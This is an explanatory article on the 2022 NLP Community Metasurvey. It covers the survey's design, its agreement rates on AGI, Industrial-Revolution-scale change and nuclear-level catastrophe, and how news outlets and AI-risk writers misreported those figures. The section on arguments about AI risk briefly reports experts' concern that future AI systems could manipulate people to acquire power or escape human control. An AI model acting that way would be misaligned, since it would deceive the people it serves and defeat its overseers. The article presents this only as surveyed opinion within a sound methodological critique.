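# The NLP Community Metasurvey on AGI, revolutionary social change and catastrophe

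## How the NLP Community Metasurvey was carried out

The NLP Community Metasurvey was an opinion survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI research that deals with human language and includes work on language models. Julian Michael and ten co-authors ran it online in May and June 2022. Respondents said whether they agreed with contested statements about the field, then guessed what share of their colleagues would agree.

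*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) reports the survey's three best-known results. Among respondents who took a side, 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI as broadly capable as people. 73% agreed that automation through AI could plausibly transform society this century on at least the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and 36% agreed that decisions made by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. How much we can conclude from these figures about the field, or about the future of AI, depends a good deal on who answered and on how little it took to count as agreeing.

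### The field in mid-2022

A few years before the survey, Google's language model BERT had beaten earlier neural networks on many language tasks. Much of the field began trying to explain why and competing on benchmarks, the standardised tests NLP researchers used to measure progress. In an oral history published by Quanta Magazine (2025), Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen recalled that "everybody was writing papers about BERT", and that as a young postdoc she accepted this as what the field was doing.

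Far larger models followed, among them OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and Google's PaLM in 2022. Their fluent and versatile output revived arguments about when AGI might arrive and whether the field was moving toward it at all. In a related dispute, some researchers thought that existing methods would solve most problems in NLP given enough data and computing power, while others expected to need ideas from linguistics or cognitive science. OpenAI released ChatGPT later in 2022, after the survey, so respondents answered before language models had become a household product.

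Michael wrote in *Call for Participation in the NLP Community Metasurvey* (2022), sent to a linguistics mailing list on 19 May, that on questions like these "it's often unclear what counts as general consensus". Most of his co-authors worked at New York University (NYU), with others at the University of Washington and Johns Hopkins University. Samuel Bowman, an NYU professor, was the investigator named on the consent form. By the time the final paper appeared, three of the eleven researchers were affiliated with AI companies: Bowman with Anthropic, Alicia Parrish with Google and Alex Wang with Cohere. Eric and Wendy Schmidt, Apple and the US National Science Foundation funded the project.

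### The PhilPapers surveys and false sociological beliefs

The design of the NLP Community Metasurvey came from philosophy. In November 2009, David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers on 30 questions, such as whether they were theists or atheists and whether they thought the mind was physical. *What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2013) reports that 931 of the 1,972 regular faculty members at 99 leading departments completed this PhilPapers Survey, a response rate of 47%. Bourget and Chalmers also ran a Metasurvey, in which philosophers predicted how their colleagues would answer. According to PhilPapers, 727 people took it. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, also by Bourget and Chalmers, reports a later survey of 1,785 philosophers on 100 questions.

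The reason for asking people to predict each other's answers comes from Bourget and Chalmers. They noted that some views in any field are "received wisdom", which a writer can use as premises without defending them, while anyone who rejects them is expected to argue against them. They thought a view's status as received wisdom was more likely to depend on what most people in the field *believe* most people believe than on what most people actually believe, and the two can differ.

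They gave the example of a philosopher who accepts the analytic-synthetic distinction, which separates sentences that are true by their meaning alone ("all bachelors are unmarried") from sentences whose truth depends on how the world is. Appealing to the distinction would strengthen the article she is writing, but she leaves it out solely because she thinks a large majority of philosophers reject it. If a large majority in fact accept it, her mistake about her colleagues' views has made her article worse by her own standards.

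A real result was close to this example. In the PhilPapers Metasurvey, faculty in the target departments predicted an even split on this distinction, but 71% of those who took a side accepted it. Bourget and Chalmers, in *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys*, found that on many questions the average prediction was off by 20 percentage points or more.

Michael, Holtzman and their colleagues suspected something similar in NLP. They used "sociological belief" to mean a belief about what other people in the field think. Such a belief is false if it does not match what those people answer when asked. Their preprint, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), describes the harm these false beliefs can do. A junior researcher may drop a topic she thinks important because she expects reviewers not to value it. An author may spend pages defending a supposedly provocative position that most readers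 already hold, or build an argument on a premise that many of them reject. Michael and his colleagues doubted that talks, panels and social media would correct these errors, since people gravitate to others like themselves and the loudest voices get amplified.

The gap between predicted and actual agreement was widest on scaling. Respondents predicted on average that 47% would agree that scaled-up versions of existing techniques could solve practically any important NLP problem, but 17% actually agreed.

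The NLP Community Metasurvey asked for predictions about all active NLP researchers, but these could be checked only against the answers of those who took it. A prediction can therefore miss because the predictor is wrong about the field or because the respondents differ from the field, so a gap between predicted and actual answers is not always evidence of a false belief.

### Choosing and testing the statements

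The NLP Community Metasurvey was designed to cover issues that NLP researchers often discussed and openly disagreed about, particularly ones on which people seemed to see themselves as a minority or take their own view for granted. Its authors also wanted issues where knowing colleagues' opinions better would help people communicate. They drew up a long list, discussed it, and voted, keeping roughly the top 30. The final questionnaire had 32 agree-or-disagree statements in six sections, with four statements in a section on AGI and major risks. A separate question asked where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from.

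In February and March 2022, Michael ran six pilot rounds with about 26 people from computer science and linguistics departments, mostly in the United States. Some groups leaned toward AI ethics and others toward machine learning. After taking the survey, participants joined a group video call, where he asked which statements seemed leading, why they might have refused to answer, and what might have made them give up halfway. Michael and his coauthors then revised the wording and instructions.

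The NLP Community Metasurvey still used strongly worded statements. A standard precaution against leading questions is to write a positive and a negative version of each statement and show each respondent one at random. The survey team decided against this because it would have complicated the analysis. They also argued that the direction of a statement matters, since the people who would attack a claim are not always the people who would defend its opposite.

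Respondents read each statement in full. The charts also give each statement a short summary label in bold, which respondents never saw, so anyone who quotes a label is not quoting the wording they responded to. Bourget and Chalmers included the labels in their questions, because they expected people to report the results by brief labels anyway and thought this would make such reports least misleading.

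### The answer scale

For each statement, respondents could choose "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree". There was no neutral midpoint because the authors wanted to push people to consider which side they stood on. Respondents with even a slight leaning were told to choose one of the two weak answers, for example if their view was "depends, leaning positive/negative".

People who could not choose a side had three other options, here called non-answers. "Insufficiently informed on the issue" was for those who did not understand the statement or its subject well enough to form an opinion. "Question is ill-posed" was for those who rejected the choice between agreeing and disagreeing, or who found the statement incoherent. The third was "prefer not to say".

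The authors did not define AGI because they expected some respondents to object to any definition. They told respondents to answer using the definition they thought the community should use. Two respondents with identical expectations about future AI systems could therefore give opposite answers to a statement about AGI.

The headline percentages are agreement rates. To get one, the authors added the "agree" and "weakly agree" answers and divided by the number of people who took a side, leaving out the non-answers. Suppose that 100 people respond to each of two invented statements:

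| Answer | Statement A | Statement B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agree | 9 | 45 |
| Weakly agree | 45 | 9 |
| Weakly disagree | 27 | 9 |
| Disagree | 9 | 27 |
| Non-answers | 10 | 10 |
| Agreement rate | 54 ÷ 90 = 60% | 54 ÷ 90 = 60% |

Both statements get 60%, but B has 45 firm supporters and A has nine, and most of the people who agreed with A may only barely agree. The percentage also excludes people who gave no answer, so 60% here represents only 54 of the 100 people. In the real survey, excluding non-answers usually had a small effect, since they stayed below 20% for every statement and below 10% for three quarters of them. Combining weak and firm agreement matters more. Michael and colleagues caution that their totals probably include many people who do not strongly hold the opinion their answer indicates, and they ask readers to keep the weak answers in mind.

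### Predicting colleagues' answers

Each section ended with meta-questions, which asked respondents to predict the agreement rate for every statement they had just seen. Respondents were told to count both "agree" and "weakly agree" as agreement and to exclude non-answers, as the authors would when calculating the actual rate. They chose from five bands (0–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80% and 80–100%), whereas the PhilPapers Metasurvey required philosophers to give exact percentages. Respondents could skip a prediction, though the authors encouraged them to give their best guess.

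The NLP Community Metasurvey averaged the predictions by treating each band as its midpoint. If three people choose 40–60% and a fourth chooses 80–100%, the average is (50 + 50 + 50 + 90) ÷ 4 = 60%. This method is simple but loses information. Someone who expects 2% agreement and someone who expects 18% both count as 10%, so the method may understate how widely guesses vary. It also means that no average can fall below 10% or rise above 90%. Uncertainty pulls guesses toward the middle too, so an average near 50% may mean that respondents know an issue divides the field, or that many of them had no idea.

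Respondents also rated their confidence in their predictions, but these ratings were a poor indicator of accuracy. Those who called themselves completely confident were off by 20.9 percentage points on average, the most of any group, while the "slightly confident" were off by 18.5, the least. The researchers had considered dropping the less confident predictions but kept them all after seeing this result.

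### Recruitment and respondents

The NLP Community Metasurvey targeted people who had published at least two papers in the previous three years in the core venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose conferences and journals are where NLP researchers mainly publish. This gave respondents a definite group to make predictions about. The instructions gave its size as about 5,650 people, but a later count found that 6,323 had qualified during the survey period.

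Anyone doing NLP research could take part. The organizers advertised the survey on Twitter, where other users shared the original announcement more than 100 times, and by email to the ACL's members. Four of the organizers handed out flyers and stickers at the ACL's 2022 conference in Dublin. The organizers also posted in several Slack channels, and one shared the survey on the Chinese platform WeChat. To reach senior researchers, they sent personal invitations to 568 authors with at least eight qualifying papers since 2019.

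The questionnaire took about 20 minutes. As an incentive, the authors promised to donate $10 for each of the first 1,000 respondents, who could each choose one of four non-profit organisations or funds to receive the money. They donated $4,570 in total, and the largest share, $1,650, went to a fund run by the charity evaluator GiveWell.

In all, 480 people completed the survey, and 327 of them reported that they had the two ACL papers. All the published results cover only these 327 people, about 5% of the target population. Bourget and Chalmers had emailed every member of their target group, with up to two reminders, and heard from almost half. The Metasurvey's open invitation and 5% response leave far more room for selection bias, which arises when the people who answer a survey differ in their views from those who do not.

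Michael and colleagues posted their results on the preprint server arXiv in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. They presented the peer-reviewed version as a poster at the ACL's conference in Toronto on 11 July 2023, in a session on the theme "Reality Check". That version has the same headline percentages and a much longer discussion of the survey's limitations. It also adds that opinions on AGI and scaling may have shifted since mid-2022, with a reference to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in the meantime.

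## What respondents said about AGI, social change and catastrophe

The table gives the actual agreement rate and the average prediction for each of the four statements in the section "AGI and Major Risks".

| Statement (paraphrased) | Agreed | Predicted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Understanding how AGI might develop, and its benefits and risks, should be "a significant priority" for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
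| Recent large-scale machine learning, such as language modelling and reinforcement learning, represents "significant steps" toward AGI | 57% | 57% |
| Automation of labour through AI "could plausibly" bring economic and social change this century on at least the scale of the Industrial Revolution | 73% | 57% |
| It is "plausible" that decisions made by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |

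Someone who expects AGI to be wholly beneficial could agree that it should be a priority, since the statement covers benefits as well as risks. The statement's short label, "AGI is an important concern", sounds more like worry. The label for the statement on social change includes the word "soon", but respondents read "in this century", which meant within the next 78 years.

The statements on social change and catastrophe do not mention AGI, so a respondent could think the idea of AGI is confused and still expect many separate, specialised systems to transform work. 23% of respondents accepted that revolutionary change was plausible but rejected AGI as a priority, which is more than half of the 42% who rejected AGI as a priority. Michael and colleagues suggest that discussions of AI's large-scale effects may therefore not need to involve the debate about AGI. That seems right, although some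 of the 23% may have expected AGI but thought it was a matter for researchers outside NLP.

Respondents predicted almost the same level of agreement on AGI as a priority, progress toward AGI and revolutionary change. They were right about AGI but underestimated agreement on revolutionary change by 16 points. Michael and colleagues take the accurate predictions about AGI to show that the field knows the subject is controversial. They advise authors writing for a broad NLP audience not to assume either that AGI is coming soon or that the concept is ill-defined. But uncertain respondents tend to guess near the middle anyway, so the accurate predictions are weaker evidence that the field knows this than they seem. The prediction for catastrophe is a little more impressive because the actual figure was further from the middle.

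### Which answers went together

Among respondents who thought AGI should be a priority, 74% also saw recent work as a significant step toward it, compared with 37% of those who did not think it should be a priority. Since 58% of respondents thought AGI should be a priority (see table), these shares imply that roughly 43% accepted both statements and 26% rejected both. The remaining 31% split about evenly between people who wanted AGI to be a priority but did not see recent work as a significant step toward it, and people who saw such a step but did not want AGI to be a priority.

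Michael and colleagues used rank correlations to compare answers across the whole questionnaire. These run from −1 to +1, and a positive value means that people who agreed more with one statement tended to agree more with the other. Michael and colleagues counted non-answers as a midpoint between weak disagreement and weak agreement, but leaving them out gave nearly identical results. All four statements on AGI and major risks were positively correlated with one another.

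Outside that section, the belief that correlated most strongly with seeing progress toward AGI was that language models can understand language (0.42). The statement was that some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, could in principle understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Respondents split almost evenly, with 51% agreeing. Those who agreed were less likely to think that the field focuses too much on scale (−0.35), or that solving some important problems will require explicit representations of linguistic structure (−0.38).

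Michael and colleagues call these the "LM optimist" and "LM pessimist" positions (LM stands for language model). They add that the correlations are weak to moderate and that individuals do not divide cleanly into two camps. Even with a correlation of 0.42, many respondents could have thought that language models could never understand anything and still seen them as a step toward AGI.

Michael and colleagues also used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find sets of answers that tend to vary together across respondents. They gave these components informal names. The table shows the three largest components and the five answers most strongly associated with each.

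| Component | Share of variation | Answers that went together |
|---|---:|---|
| Scaling maximalism | 11.7% | Text-only models can understand language; so can models trained on images and other data; carbon footprint is not a major concern; there is not too much focus on scale; linguistic structure is not necessary |
| Concern about fast progress | 5.5% | AGI is a priority; recent work is a step toward AGI; releasing easily misused systems is unethical; carbon footprint is a major concern; revolutionary change is plausible |
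| Deep learning pessimism | 5.2% | Research on explainable models is on the wrong track; so is research on interpreting black-box models; most NLP research is of dubious scientific value; catastrophe is plausible; NLP's future impact will not be good |

The metasurvey lists catastrophe with the pessimistic answers about deep learning, and AGI and revolutionary change with concern about fast progress. One possible reason is that people can fear AI because they think it works badly. If researchers cannot explain what a system is doing, and much of the science behind it is poor, using it in important decisions is dangerous even if it is nowhere near AGI.

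In written comments, a few respondents said that a mistake by an AI system used as a minor indicator could be catastrophic if international relations were tense enough. Others called the idea of AI causing a nuclear war ridiculous, because nobody would hand it the "big red button". The 36% who agreed may therefore have had different disasters in mind, so we cannot read the figure as the share of NLP researchers who feared a superhuman AI escaping control.

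The components are weak evidence, however. The one that includes catastrophe explains about a twentieth of the variation in the data, and answers outside its top five may still be associated with it, though less strongly. Catastrophe was also positively correlated with both AGI statements, so the people worried about unreliable systems overlapped with those worried about fast progress. Michael and colleagues say the components are probably not very useful for reasoning about what any individual believes.

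### Few believed in scaling alone

Only 17% of respondents agreed with the statement on scaling up existing techniques, yet 57% said recent large-scale work was a significant step toward AGI. These results are consistent because the scaling statement was a much stronger claim.

Michael and colleagues wrote the statement about scaling as a strong version of the "Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton's argument that general methods which exploit computing power are ultimately the most effective. To agree, a respondent had to think that established techniques, with the data and computing power that could exist this century, would be sufficient to solve any important real-world problem in NLP. Anyone who thought that even one such problem needed a new idea had reason to disagree. Respondents could agree that recent work was a significant step toward AGI without taking a view on whether the same methods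 could achieve it.

Since 57% saw a significant step toward AGI and 83% rejected the scaling claim, at least 40% of respondents must have done both, leaving aside small differences in who gave non-answers. Other results also suggest doubts about relying on scale. 50% thought that some important problems would require representations of language structure grounded in linguistic theory, and 51% thought that some would require strong assumptions designed into a system by experts (inductive biases). 72% thought the field was focusing too much on scaling up its models.

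People who thought that language models could understand language were somewhat more likely to accept the scaling claim (a correlation of 0.30), but most of them still did not accept it. The 57% therefore does not show that NLP researchers expected existing methods to lead to AGI.

Respondents overestimated support for scaling by 30 points. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of large models such as PaLM did not reflect what the research community believed. They also acknowledge that, because scaling is strongly associated with industry and 73% of respondents worked in academia, people may have predicted the answers of a group with more industry researchers than the one surveyed. Guesses about scaling varied widely, so the average of 47% does not mean that most people expected an even split.

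### Expecting good while fearing catastrophe

In the section on ethics, 87% of respondents agreed that NLP research would have a positive impact on the world in future, "on net". Of these, 32% also thought that an AI catastrophe was plausible. Among those who disagreed that the impact would be positive, 60% thought so. Weighting each rate by the size of its group gives back the overall figure:

(0.87 × 0.32) + (0.13 × 0.60) = 0.278 + 0.078 = 0.356, or about 36%.

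The 60% is based on only about 43 people (13% of 327), and some of the 327 gave non-answers, so a handful of different responses would have changed it noticeably.

By the same calculation, about 28% of respondents both expected NLP to do good and thought catastrophe plausible. Michael and colleagues put this figure at 23%. The likeliest explanation is that they divided by all 327 respondents, including people who had given a non-answer to one of the two statements. 23% of 327 is about 75 people, and 75 is 28% of about 270. This would mean that some 57 people had not taken a side on both statements, which is possible given that non-answers stayed below 20% on each. (This 23% has nothing to do with the 23% who accepted revolutionary change but rejected AGI as a priority.)

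Nearly four in five of the 36% of respondents who thought catastrophe plausible also expected NLP's future impact to be good. Pessimists about NLP's impact were more likely to think catastrophe plausible, but there were few of them.

Michael and colleagues offer two explanations for this combination. Respondents may have called a catastrophe plausible without thinking it likely, or they may have thought the potential benefits large enough to outweigh the risk. Also, one statement was about the impact of NLP research, while the other was about AI and machine learning systems in general. A researcher could expect machine translation and search to do a lot of good and still worry about military uses of other kinds of AI.

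A later survey that asked for probabilities found the same mixture of hope and fear. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues and who answered in October 2023. When asked about the long-run effect of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the pessimists gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. The survey covered a broader field than NLP and took place after the release of ChatGPT, so its percentages are not comparable with the Metasurvey's.

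Many comments criticized the catastrophe statement. Some respondents thought "all-out nuclear war" was far too extreme a comparison and said they would have agreed with a milder statement. Michael and colleagues conclude that the 36% figure underestimates how many respondents were seriously concerned about negative impacts from AI. That is a fair conclusion about negative impacts in general, but not about catastrophes on the scale the statement describes. Other respondents objected to the phrase "decisions made by AI" because people choose the training data, design the system and decide where to deploy it. Someone who held this view strictly might have disagreed with the statement while being just as worried about the outcome.

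### Women and underrepresented minorities

Women and people who considered themselves members of an underrepresented minority in NLP were more likely to agree that an AI catastrophe was plausible. Overall, 36% of the 327 respondents agreed, compared with 46% of the 81 women and 53% of the 85 self-described minority members. Agreement was therefore roughly 33% among everyone other than women and 30% among everyone outside the minority group. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as an underrepresented minority, and some women may have counted themselves in it, so the two results are not necessarily independent.

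Michael and colleagues suggest that these groups were more pessimistic about society's ability to manage dangerous technology, perhaps because existing technology has harmed them disproportionately. In the preprint, they also raise the possibility that minority respondents expected AI to harm them before it harmed society as a whole. These explanations are conjecture, because the questionnaire had no questions about why people thought a catastrophe was plausible or whom they expected it to hurt.

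Women also gave more critical answers than men on questions unrelated to nuclear-scale catastrophe. Among women, 78% thought the carbon footprint of large models should be a major concern, compared with 51% of men, and 74% thought it unethical to release a system that people can easily misuse, compared with 53% of men. Both gaps are wider than the gap on catastrophe, which may reflect a more general difference in attitudes to the technology.

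A similar difference exists among the general public. A 2021 poll of 125,911 people in 121 countries, included in Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*, found that 42% of men and 35% of women expected AI to mostly help people in their country over the next 20 years. Women were barely more likely than men to expect it to mostly harm them (29% against 27%).

Respondents differed more by gender and region on whether language models could understand language. 58% of men agreed that they could, against 37% of women, and 61% of people living in the United States agreed, against 31% of people in Europe. But no demographic characteristic had a correlation stronger than 0.25 with any answer in the survey. Respondents' views on language understanding predicted their views on progress toward AGI better than their gender, employer or country did.

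## How the findings were reported and used in arguments about AI risk

The NLP Community Metasurvey got two rounds of press coverage. A few news sites and newsletters wrote about the preprint in 2022. The second round came in April 2023, after Stanford University's AI Index summarised the results. By then, ChatGPT had made AI risk a mainstream subject. Fortune and others relied on Stanford's summary, and some of them mistakenly attributed the survey to Stanford.

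### The AI Index's summary

The AI Index gave the survey six pages in its chapter on public opinion. Its charts show agreement rates but not respondents' predictions of those rates. They use short labels instead of the full statements, much as Bourget and Chalmers had expected people to do with their own survey of philosophers.

The label for the 73% result, "AI could soon lead to revolutionary societal change", replaces the survey statement's "in this century" with "soon" and leaves out "plausibly". Someone who expected such change in the 2080s should have agreed with the statement but would reject the label. The AI Index used "could soon" in its text and in the highlights at the front of the chapter, which omit the other three results on AGI and major risks.

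Some labels are weaker than the statements they stand for. "Recent progress is moving us towards AGI" drops the word "significant", so a researcher who saw only small steps could accept it. "AI decisions could cause nuclear-level catastrophe" leaves out the statement's time limit. But the word "soon" in another label matters more than the other changes, because people use it to argue about what to do now.

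The AI Index also reports that 480 people completed the survey and that 68% of them had two ACL papers, but omits that the percentages cover only those 68%, or 327 people. It describes the catastrophe result less dramatically than later headlines did, reporting that a large majority expected revolutionary change but "only 36%" felt that AI decisions could cause a nuclear-level catastrophe.

### Press coverage

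Fortune's *A.I. could lead to a ‘nuclear-level catastrophe’* (Bove, 2023) drew on the AI Index, as did the technology site Futurism. Atlas VPN, an internet privacy company, also used the AI Index in a press release, which Electronic Specifier published as *36% of researchers fear nuclear-level AI catastrophe*. The Decoder's *Where AI researchers agree* was based on the paper itself. The table compares the wording of these reports with what respondents read.

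| Source | Revolutionary change (73%) | Catastrophe (36%) |
|---|---|---|
| Statement in the survey | "could plausibly lead to" it "in this century" | "It is plausible that" AI decisions "could cause" it "this century" |
| Short label, AI Index | AI "could soon lead to" it | AI decisions "could cause" it |
| Bove | AI "might soon spark" it | Researchers are "warning" that AI decisions "could lead to" it |
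| Futurism | AI "could soon lead to" it | AI "could cause" it |
| The Decoder | Automation is "potentially problematic for society" | No mention |
| Electronic Specifier | AI "could soon lead to" it | AI "will cause" it "within this century" |

The Atlas VPN release changed the survey's wording the most. It opened with the claim that more than a third of "credible AI experts" believed AI *will* cause such a catastrophe, and later quoted the survey statement with "possible" in place of "plausible". The respondents it counted had agreed that such a catastrophe was plausible, which is weaker than saying it will happen and stronger than saying it is possible.

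The Decoder presented the 73% agreement as worry about harm. The statement took no position on whether the change would be good or bad, so both people who welcomed a new Industrial Revolution and people who dreaded one could agree with it. The Decoder then suggested that industry's dominance of research might explain this worry, which the survey had not found.

Bove wrote that many experts saw AI as a watershed for society but that 36% "don't mean that as a positive". But nearly four in five of those who thought a catastrophe plausible also expected NLP research to do good overall. The researchers had answered the survey almost a year earlier, but Bove did not give its date and discussed the results alongside ChatGPT, the race between Google and Microsoft, and the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. A reader would naturally assume that the researchers were reacting to these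 events. The article also called them "Stanford researchers".

Futurism added a caveat that the 36% covered only an AI "making a choice on its own", not human misuse of AI. That is a reasonable interpretation of "decisions made by AI", and it would exclude a terrorist who used AI to design a weapon. But respondents' comments show that some of them were thinking of more ordinary failures, in which a system gives people a wrong reading and they act on it.

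Futurism and the Atlas VPN release both found it odd that only 41% of researchers wanted AI regulated "despite" these concerns. The result is less puzzling than they suggest, since only 36% had agreed with the statement about catastrophe. The statement about regulation also concerned NLP systems, not AI in general. Michael and colleagues meant it as a weak claim that there should be any regulation at all, but respondents asked whether it covered development or only deployment, and whether general laws on energy use or data privacy counted.

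The 2022 coverage also had problems, though IFLScience stayed fairly close to the survey, reporting that around a third of researchers believed AI could cause a catastrophe on a par with nuclear war. The headline of the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge's *What You May Have Missed #2* put "all-out nuclear war" in brackets after "global catastrophe", as if war were the predicted event and not a measure of how bad the catastrophe would be. BroBible introduced the results for women and minorities by asking readers to imagine autonomous drones "with evil intent".

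### Uses in arguments about AI risk

One of the survey's authors presented the results in a post on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. The post's title, which begins *Survey of NLP Researchers*, describes NLP as contributing to AGI progress and a major catastrophe as plausible, although 64% of those who took a side had rejected the statement about catastrophe. The post puts the 73% result under the heading "AGI could be revolutionary" and the 36% result under "AGI could be catastrophic". Neither survey statement mentions AGI, but the post quotes the survey's wording directly after these headings, so readers could see the difference.

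One commenter called the results a "positive update", having expected fewer NLP researchers to take AGI seriously or prioritize understanding its risks, and more to believe in scaling alone. This is a modest use of the survey, since the commenter drew a conclusion only about researchers' opinions, not about how dangerous AI is.

In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, Bowman (2023) argued that nobody had a reliable technique for steering language models. He wrote that some experts thought future systems could fail in dramatic ways, including by manipulating people to acquire power, and that surveys suggest "these concerns are fairly broadly shared". As evidence, he cited the 36% and a survey of machine learning researchers, most of whom gave more than a 10% chance that humans would fail to control advanced AI and go extinct as a result.

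Bowman, who co-wrote the Metasurvey, quoted the catastrophe statement in full, including the word "plausible". He gave the sample as 480 people, not 327. The statement does not mention power-seeking or loss of control, so a respondent who had imagined a faulty warning system setting off a war would have agreed with it without sharing the concern Bowman was describing. The 36% agreement rate shows that worry about AI catastrophe in general was fairly common, but not how much of it was about systems that seek power.

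Bowman also cited a survey result that went against his own argument. He said further research might overcome the limits of current language models, but noted that many experts disagreed, with 51% of respondents saying that some important problems would require strong assumptions designed by experts.

The Next Platform, a technology news site, relayed Bowman's evidence as polls suggesting that "there is a greater than 10 percent chance" of extinction through loss of control. Bowman had reported how many researchers gave such an estimate, but the site presented the estimate itself as the finding.

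Others cited the 36% figure mainly for its authority. *Nuclear-level catastrophe*, a February 2023 blog post (dw2, 2023), opens with the figure and stresses that it comes from "a rather special group of people", published researchers in the field. Improve the News, a site that sets out opposing views of a story, used it in a case for pausing AI development. The argument was that if a third of researchers warn of a major catastrophe, and nearly three quarters believe that AI could *soon* transform society, it is time to stop and work out how to avoid the danger. Respondents were not shown the word "soon", which gives this argument much of its urgency. The opposing view on the site was that a pause would solve nothing and would hold back work on problems such as inequity and climate change.

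The survey is good evidence for a more limited claim, that the idea of an AI catastrophe was not a fringe one among NLP researchers. A third of respondents called a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war plausible, close to the 37% that respondents had predicted on average. These were working researchers recruited for their NLP publications, not for any interest in AI risk, and most of them thought their field had a good effect on the world. They answered before ChatGPT was released, so the alarm of 2023 did not influence them. Even if the true share in the target population were half as large, it would amount to more than 1,100 researchers.

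Michael and colleagues say the NLP community may need to discuss the risks of AI in more depth, because the stakes are extremely high and a substantial minority is concerned. Even a small chance of catastrophe would be worth studying, so their argument does not depend on knowing how likely one is. The survey shows that many people in the field were unwilling to dismiss the possibility.

### What "plausible" can mean

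Another commenter on LessWrong objected that "plausible" is a fuzzy word. Some people might take it to mean a chance of 1% or more, and others only that they would accept the scenario as the plot of a film. Michael and colleagues acknowledge in the final paper that respondents may have read the word weakly, as "possible", or strongly, as "likely".

Of the respondents who took a side on the catastrophe statement, 36% agreed with it. This figure is not the probability of a catastrophe. The same share could reflect very different estimates of the risk, since one group of researchers might call any chance of at least 1% plausible, while another might reserve the word for chances of at least 25%.

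| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lowest chance they call plausible | 1% | 25% |
| Estimate of the 36 who agree | 2% | 40% |
| Estimate of the 64 who disagree | 0.1% | 10% |
| Agreement rate | 36% | 36% |
| Average estimate | 0.8% | 20.8% |

Both groups would produce the same headline, but the average estimate in group B is about 26 times as high as in group A. The people in B who disagree with the statement give a catastrophe five times the probability given by the people in A who agree with it. Real respondents probably had different thresholds, and the survey included no question about them.

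This uncertainty weakens the 36% as a warning, but it also affects how to read the other 64% of those who took a side. If everyone had taken "plausible" to mean "not impossible", that 64% thought there was no chance at all of AI decisions causing such a catastrophe in the next 78 years, which would be a remarkably confident view. Many of them probably had a higher threshold in mind and would have given the catastrophe some chance if asked.

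The co-author replied to the commenter that much of the variation in wording came from the pilot rounds, where participants had pushed for framings that people would see as controversial or up for debate. That suits a survey about disagreements, but the 36% figure therefore partly reflects how strong a claim the survey asked about. Presumably, fewer people would have agreed that a catastrophe was "likely", and more that it was "possible".

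Asking respondents for a probability avoids this difficulty. Grace and colleagues did so in 2023 and found that 38% of their respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, with a median estimate of 5%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) uses the 38% figure to argue that experts are worried, much as others had used the Metasurvey. The Metasurvey's percentage is similar, but that is no reason to think the NLP researchers also meant "at least 10%".

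### Other problems with the wording

Few people have a considered view on whether AI will change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, or on how bad an all-out nuclear war would be. Michael and colleagues say such extreme reference points may be too far from respondents' usual thinking for them to give well-calibrated answers. The survey also set no numerical threshold for catastrophe, whereas the experts in a study reported by the University of Queensland (2026) considered catastrophes defined by thresholds such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

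Respondents also had less than 20 seconds for each answer, because they had to respond to 32 statements and make as many predictions in about 20 minutes. Michael and colleagues suggest that people may have replaced a hard question with an easier one without noticing, which psychologists call attribute substitution. In their example, someone asked to compare AI with the Industrial Revolution instead considers whether AI will make things "very weird and different pretty soon". Respondents could similarly have answered the catastrophe statement according to whether AI worried them.

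Some answers may also have been partly a way of taking sides. Michael and colleagues think it best to treat the answers as "something between objective beliefs and signaling behavior". A researcher who associated talk of AI catastrophe with a group she disliked might disagree with the statement to distance herself from it, without having thought much about the probability. Someone who identified with the group might agree with as little thought.

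The LessWrong post says that respondents' interpretations included weapons launches caused by a system failing on inputs unlike those in its training data. People worried about this might want to keep AI away from weapons and early-warning systems, while people worried about a superhuman AI might want to limit how capable AI becomes. The 36% figure doesn't show which of these policies the respondents would have supported.

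The survey worded each statement in only one direction. People tend to agree with statements put to them, and a strongly worded statement can contain assumptions they would otherwise question. Michael and colleagues call this a serious concern but say it is partly unavoidable, because a survey about controversies has to use contestable claims. They cite their pilot rounds, the three non-answer options and the comment boxes as ways of limiting the problem.

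About 26 pilot participants can spot a confusing or loaded phrase, but they cannot show how much it shifts the result. The non-answer options let people who rejected a statement altogether avoid agreeing or disagreeing with it. They did not help when someone had a clear opinion but a different idea of what "plausible" meant, because that person would simply answer.

Showing half the respondents a reversed statement would have measured the effect of wording directly. The authors' worry about complicating the analysis was reasonable, though, because each version would have gone to only about 160 people, and their results would have had to differ by about 10 percentage points before anyone could confidently rule out chance. Reversing only a few statements, including the one on catastrophe, would have kept most of the analysis simple and still caught a large effect.

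Michael and colleagues also argue that the wording problems should affect respondents' predictions of their peers' answers as much as the answers themselves, so comparing the two remains meaningful. This is a fair defence of the survey's original purpose, which was to find out whether researchers misjudge one another's views. But it does not justify using the 36% on its own as a measure of concern about AI.

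### Whether the 36% understates serious concern

Michael and colleagues believed that the 36% figure understated serious concern about AI's negative impacts. Other survey results support this view for lesser harms. For example, 60% wanted NLP researchers to treat the carbon emissions from training large models as a major concern.

A respondent who disagreed because she found the comparison to nuclear war too extreme answered the question correctly. Her comment shows that the survey missed some worries about less severe harm, but not that it undercounted worry about a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war.

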